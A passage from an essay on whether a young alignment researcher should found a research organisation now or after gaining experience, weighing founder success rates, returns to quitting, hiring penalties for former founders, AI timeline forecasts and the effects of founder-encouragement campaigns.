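An organisation started three years later would have to keep more than 42% of its value, which means losing less than about 25% a year (0.75³ = 0.42).

The census age curve is flat between 25 and 35, which might suggest that waiting three years would not change her odds of success. If so, any value lost through delay would favour founding now.

The 25% figure depends on generous assumptions. Experience would have to cause the whole gap between 0.11% and 0.26%, and it would have to help a research organisation as much as it helps a company. The higher rate also includes founders with far more than three years in their industry. A 26-year-old who has worked on alignment since she was 22 already has more than three years in her field, so she has probably had part of the benefit. The calculation better fits someone who has just moved into alignment from another field.

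This table gives the largest yearly loss of value at which waiting is still the better choice. It leaves out the team work done by people who never start an organisation.

| Chance of success after three years | Certain to found later | 60% chance of founding later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26% (the whole gap) | 25% | 11% |
| 0.185% (half the gap) | 16% | 0.3% |
| 0.11% (no gain) | 0% | Waiting loses even if no value is lost |

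If experience causes only half of the gap and a researcher who waits has a 60% chance of founding later, waiting barely improves her odds of success. Neither assumption is extreme. She can raise her chance of founding later, for example by agreeing on a founding date with a future co-founder before she takes the job.

### Trying early and giving up

Founding is a better bet because founders can quit. Earlier studies compared founders' and employees' earnings at a single point in time and concluded that founders earned less and took more risk. Manso (2016), in *Experimentation and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, argues that this comparison misses the value of being able to try an idea and drop it.

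Nordic Business Forum's *How Safe Is Entrepreneur's Livelihood If Failing in Business?* describes a study of 5,415 people from a survey that followed the same Americans for decades. Almost 52% of their spells of self-employment lasted less than two years. People who gave up within two years earned about as much afterwards as similar people who had never tried self-employment. Those who lasted longer went on to earn 10% to 20% more than their peers, as Alsever (2016) reports in *The Unexpected Payoff of Failure*. They may have been more able to begin with, so the result for people who gave up quickly is more useful here.

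Dillon and Stanton (2017), in *Self-Employment Dynamics and the Returns to Entrepreneurship*, estimated the value of being able to return to a job after becoming self-employed. They modelled how people move between jobs and self-employment, using data on just under 7,000 American men. An average 30-year-old who became self-employed and could never return to a job would earn 6.6% less after tax over his lifetime than if he had stayed an employee. If he could return whenever he liked, he would earn 0.8% more.

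In the model, the 0.8% gain becomes a loss if the earnings of the self-employed vary only 5% less than Dillon and Stanton estimate, because the option to quit is worth less when earnings vary less. They think their estimate of the variation is more likely to be too low than too high.

In Dillon and Stanton's model, a man can try founding early, which leaves him more years to use what he learns about himself, or wait and bring more experience. They find that trying early pays better, but the gain falls mostly after age 50. This is a good reason not to put off founding until near retirement, but only a weak reason to found at 26 rather than 29.

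These studies measure the earnings of all self-employed people, including contractors and consultants. They can help our researcher estimate how much a failed attempt would cost her in earnings, but not how valuable her organisation would be.

The option to give up is also worth less in alignment research, because a founder who gets no clear sign that she is failing doesn't know when to quit. She could write down before she starts which results within a year would make her stop, and ask someone outside the organisation to judge the results.

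### How employers treat former founders

Most studies find that founders who return to employment face some penalty for having been founders, so Manso's result is more favourable than most. The most careful test is Botelho and Chang's *The Evaluation of Founder Failure and Success by Hiring Firms* (2023). They sent 2,400 applications for software engineering jobs, randomly varying whether the applicant had founded a company and how it had turned out.

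Employers called back 24% of the applicants who had never founded a company, about 16% of those whose company had failed and about 11% of those whose company had succeeded. If employers had mainly doubted the applicants' ability, the successful founders should have done better than the failed ones. Botelho and Chang conclude that employers worried more about whether a former founder would fit in and stay than about ability.

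The penalty for failed founders seemed smaller at young firms. At firms more than ten years old, failed founders were called back about 9 percentage points less often than people who had never founded anything. At younger firms the gap was about 6 points, but Botelho and Chang's figures for failed founders are too uncertain to rule out chance.

The applicants in the experiment were at the start of their careers and applying for entry-level jobs, as a 26-year-old might. But the experiment measures only how strangers respond to a CV. In *Interview with IOM Best Entrepreneurship Paper Award*, Botelho told Moser that even if founders fail, "there is still a market for their talent", and that they should think about using their contacts to find work. Botelho's result and Manso's can both be true, since someone who has to send more applications may still end up with the same pay.

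None of these studies looks separately at founders who left a doctorate or a research team, who may find it harder to return to their old work if they fail. A software engineer who fails at 28 can apply for thousands of similar jobs, but a doctoral student may lose her place and her funding, and a researcher may find that her old team has filled her post. Two years spent on grant applications and hiring could also leave either of them with few papers, and papers matter more to a research team than to a software company.

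Alignment, however, is a small field in which employers can read an applicant's work and ask people who know her. Many of its organisations are young, and founders still run many of them. The Strategic Management Society describes research in which recruiters who hoped to become entrepreneurs penalised former founders less. A failed founder may therefore have little trouble returning to the field if she has published something useful, but may struggle if she has only a closed organisation to show for two years.

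Our researcher can reduce this risk by asking for leave instead of resigning. Dillon and Stanton cite a study in which Gottlieb and co-authors found that a reform extending job-protected maternity leave moderately increased the number of mothers who became self-employed. A university or research team that would take her back after a year gives her much the same protection.

### How much time is left

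Many people in alignment would found now because they think AI will soon do most of the research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount. In its second-quarter update, the group says its timelines have shortened slightly again.

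Writing software is only part of doing research, so AI could take much longer, perhaps decades, to do most of the research. The table below therefore covers dates from two to 24 years away.

To see how the date changes the choice, suppose an organisation needs a year to get going and then does equally useful work each year until AI takes over.

| Years until AI takes over the research | Useful years if she founds now | Useful years if she founds in three years | Share of value kept |
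|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| 10 | 9 | 6 | 67% |
| 24 | 23 | 20 | 87% |

If three years of experience raised her odds from 0.11% to 0.26%, waiting would be better as long as the organisation kept more than 42% of its value. It would keep that much if AI takes over more than about six years from now. If experience caused only half of the gap, AI would have to take over more than about eight years from now for waiting to be better.

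A researcher who expects AI to take over in two years has no time to wait before founding an organisation, but she has a better argument for joining a team today than for founding one. In an existing team, she could do two years of useful work. A new organisation with five researchers, including her, would do five years' worth of work, all in its second year. It would need a 40% chance of success for its expected output to match her own contribution to a team, even if the other four would otherwise have done nothing useful.

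The case for founding quickly is strongest when a prospective founder expects AI to arrive in about three to six years, but few people can be that sure of the date. If she thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in five years or in 24, founding now yields 13.5 useful years on average and founding later yields 10.5, so waiting preserves 78% of the value. Alignment work may matter far more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have had time to do it. If she counts each year as ten times as valuable in that case, waiting preserves 48%. Waiting would still be the better choice if experience caused the whole gap in success rates, but not if it caused half.

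The assumption that useful work stops on a particular day is crude. Even with an AI that writes software well, someone would still have to choose the experiments and check the results, and a small organisation might get more done with such an AI than a large one does today. Some important research may also be impossible until more capable models exist. In either case, an organisation started in 2029 could be worth more than one started now.

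### Whether there is a good team to join

This assumes that a good team will hire her, but junior jobs have become harder to find across the technology industry. Burleigh (2026) reports in *AI start-ups are snubbing entry-level talent in favor of Silicon Valley men* that startups building products with AI employ about 15% fewer entry-level workers than other startups. At large public technology companies, the share of staff aged 21 to 25 fell from 15% in January 2023 to 6.8% in August 2025. Alignment teams may hire differently, but these companies are where a young researcher might otherwise learn to build and run things.

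Training places in alignment are scarce too. MATS accepted 4.3% of applicants in summer 2025, or about 7% of those who finished the application, according to Kidd's comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*. But MATS gave six-month extensions to 75% of the researchers in its latest cohort.

A shortage of people willing to supervise doesn't seem to be the main problem there. MATS accepted every mentor who applied in summer 2022 but only 27% for its winter 2026 programme. Either it has too few places for the mentors it wants, or it thinks most applicants aren't good enough. But mentoring someone for a few months is a much smaller commitment than managing them for three years, so these figures may understate how scarce experienced supervisors are.

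Even a good team may not teach a future founder what she needs. One MATS mentor wrote in reply to Kidd that trainees' careers benefit most from projects with results they can show, even when their mentors would prefer them to think carefully. He now looks for people who would be happy to spend the whole programme thinking. A researcher who spends three years running other people's experiments will have a better CV, but she may be no better at choosing a research direction. Before accepting a job, she could ask how often junior staff propose projects and whether she would see how the team decides which ones to drop.

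The case for founding now is stronger when her alternative is weaker. Suppose she can't get a research job at all and would otherwise spend three years in an unrelated job, which does nothing for alignment and leaves her chance of success at 10%. A second attempt is then worth 3.5 instead of 0.5, because she gives up no team work to make it. With the other example figures unchanged, founding now is worth 6.0 and waiting about 2.5. This assumes that her chance of success really is 10%. Rejection by several good teams is some evidence that it is lower, though with acceptance rates this low, teams must turn away many able people.

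A funder could also offer an existing team the money to hire and supervise the applicant, which she can't do herself. That would often cost less than funding a new organisation, and it might give her the experience that makes a later one worth funding.

### Advising one person and encouraging many

Someone advising a single researcher can read her papers, ask what job she would otherwise take and judge how well she handles criticism of her plan. People running a public campaign can't do this for everyone they reach, and those who decide to found something because of the campaign may differ from those who would have done so anyway.

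Suppose that 20 alignment researchers would found organisations this year without encouragement, with an average chance of success of 15%. A campaign persuades another 30, whose average chance is only 5%, to leave good teams and found organisations too. Using the earlier values and ignoring later attempts, each extra founder is worth about 2 (5% × 60 − 95% × 1), compared with 3 if she had stayed in her team, so the campaign has done harm. But the 50 founders together have a success rate of 9% and an average value of about 4.5, which is more than 3, so someone who evaluated them all together would conclude that the campaign had succeeded.

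With these figures, someone in a good team needs about a 6.6% chance of success for founding to be the better use of her time, while someone with no useful alternative needs less than 2%. A campaign that mostly reached capable people outside the field could therefore do good even if most of its founders failed, but one that mostly drew founders from existing teams could do harm with the same success rate.

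Dillon and Stanton used their model to simulate paying men with no experience of self-employment $15,000 to try it. The share who did so in a given year rose by only 0.2 percentage points, from about 2%. The lowest-paid quarter responded most, but the lowest-paid 30% earned slightly less before tax than they would have without the payment. Well-paid men gained slightly, but few of them responded. At every level of pay, the subsidy cost more than it added to earnings.

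This is a simulation, and men with low wages are not equivalent to weak researchers, but the reason behind the result probably still applies. A fixed sum means more to someone with a poor job than to someone with a good one, so a standard grant for new founders will appeal most to people whom existing teams haven't hired. The funder will have to distinguish the excellent people in this group from those who were turned down for good reasons.

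Kidd thinks some researchers who could become great founders with practice are needlessly discouraged from trying. If he is right, encouragement might draw in people who are better than average but lack confidence. He also argues that in a healthy field many small organisations start and most fail, as startups do, but he admits that the balance of risk and reward is probably different in technology.

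Habryka worries about the people whom a campaign attracts and funders then reject. He expects many of them to feel that the field owes them support and to learn to look like good applicants, which would make it harder for funders to recognise the applicants who really are good. Kidd answers that MATS has raised its standards with every programme for four years without much pressure from rejected applicants to lower them. But someone who has left a job because campaigners told her that the field needs founders has more reason to feel let down than someone whom MATS has turned down for a training place.

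Funders can influence who comes forward by changing what they offer. Able people in good teams already have a salary, so a small grant gives them little reason to leave. They may care more about being able to come back, so a funder could pay their employer to keep the job open for a year.
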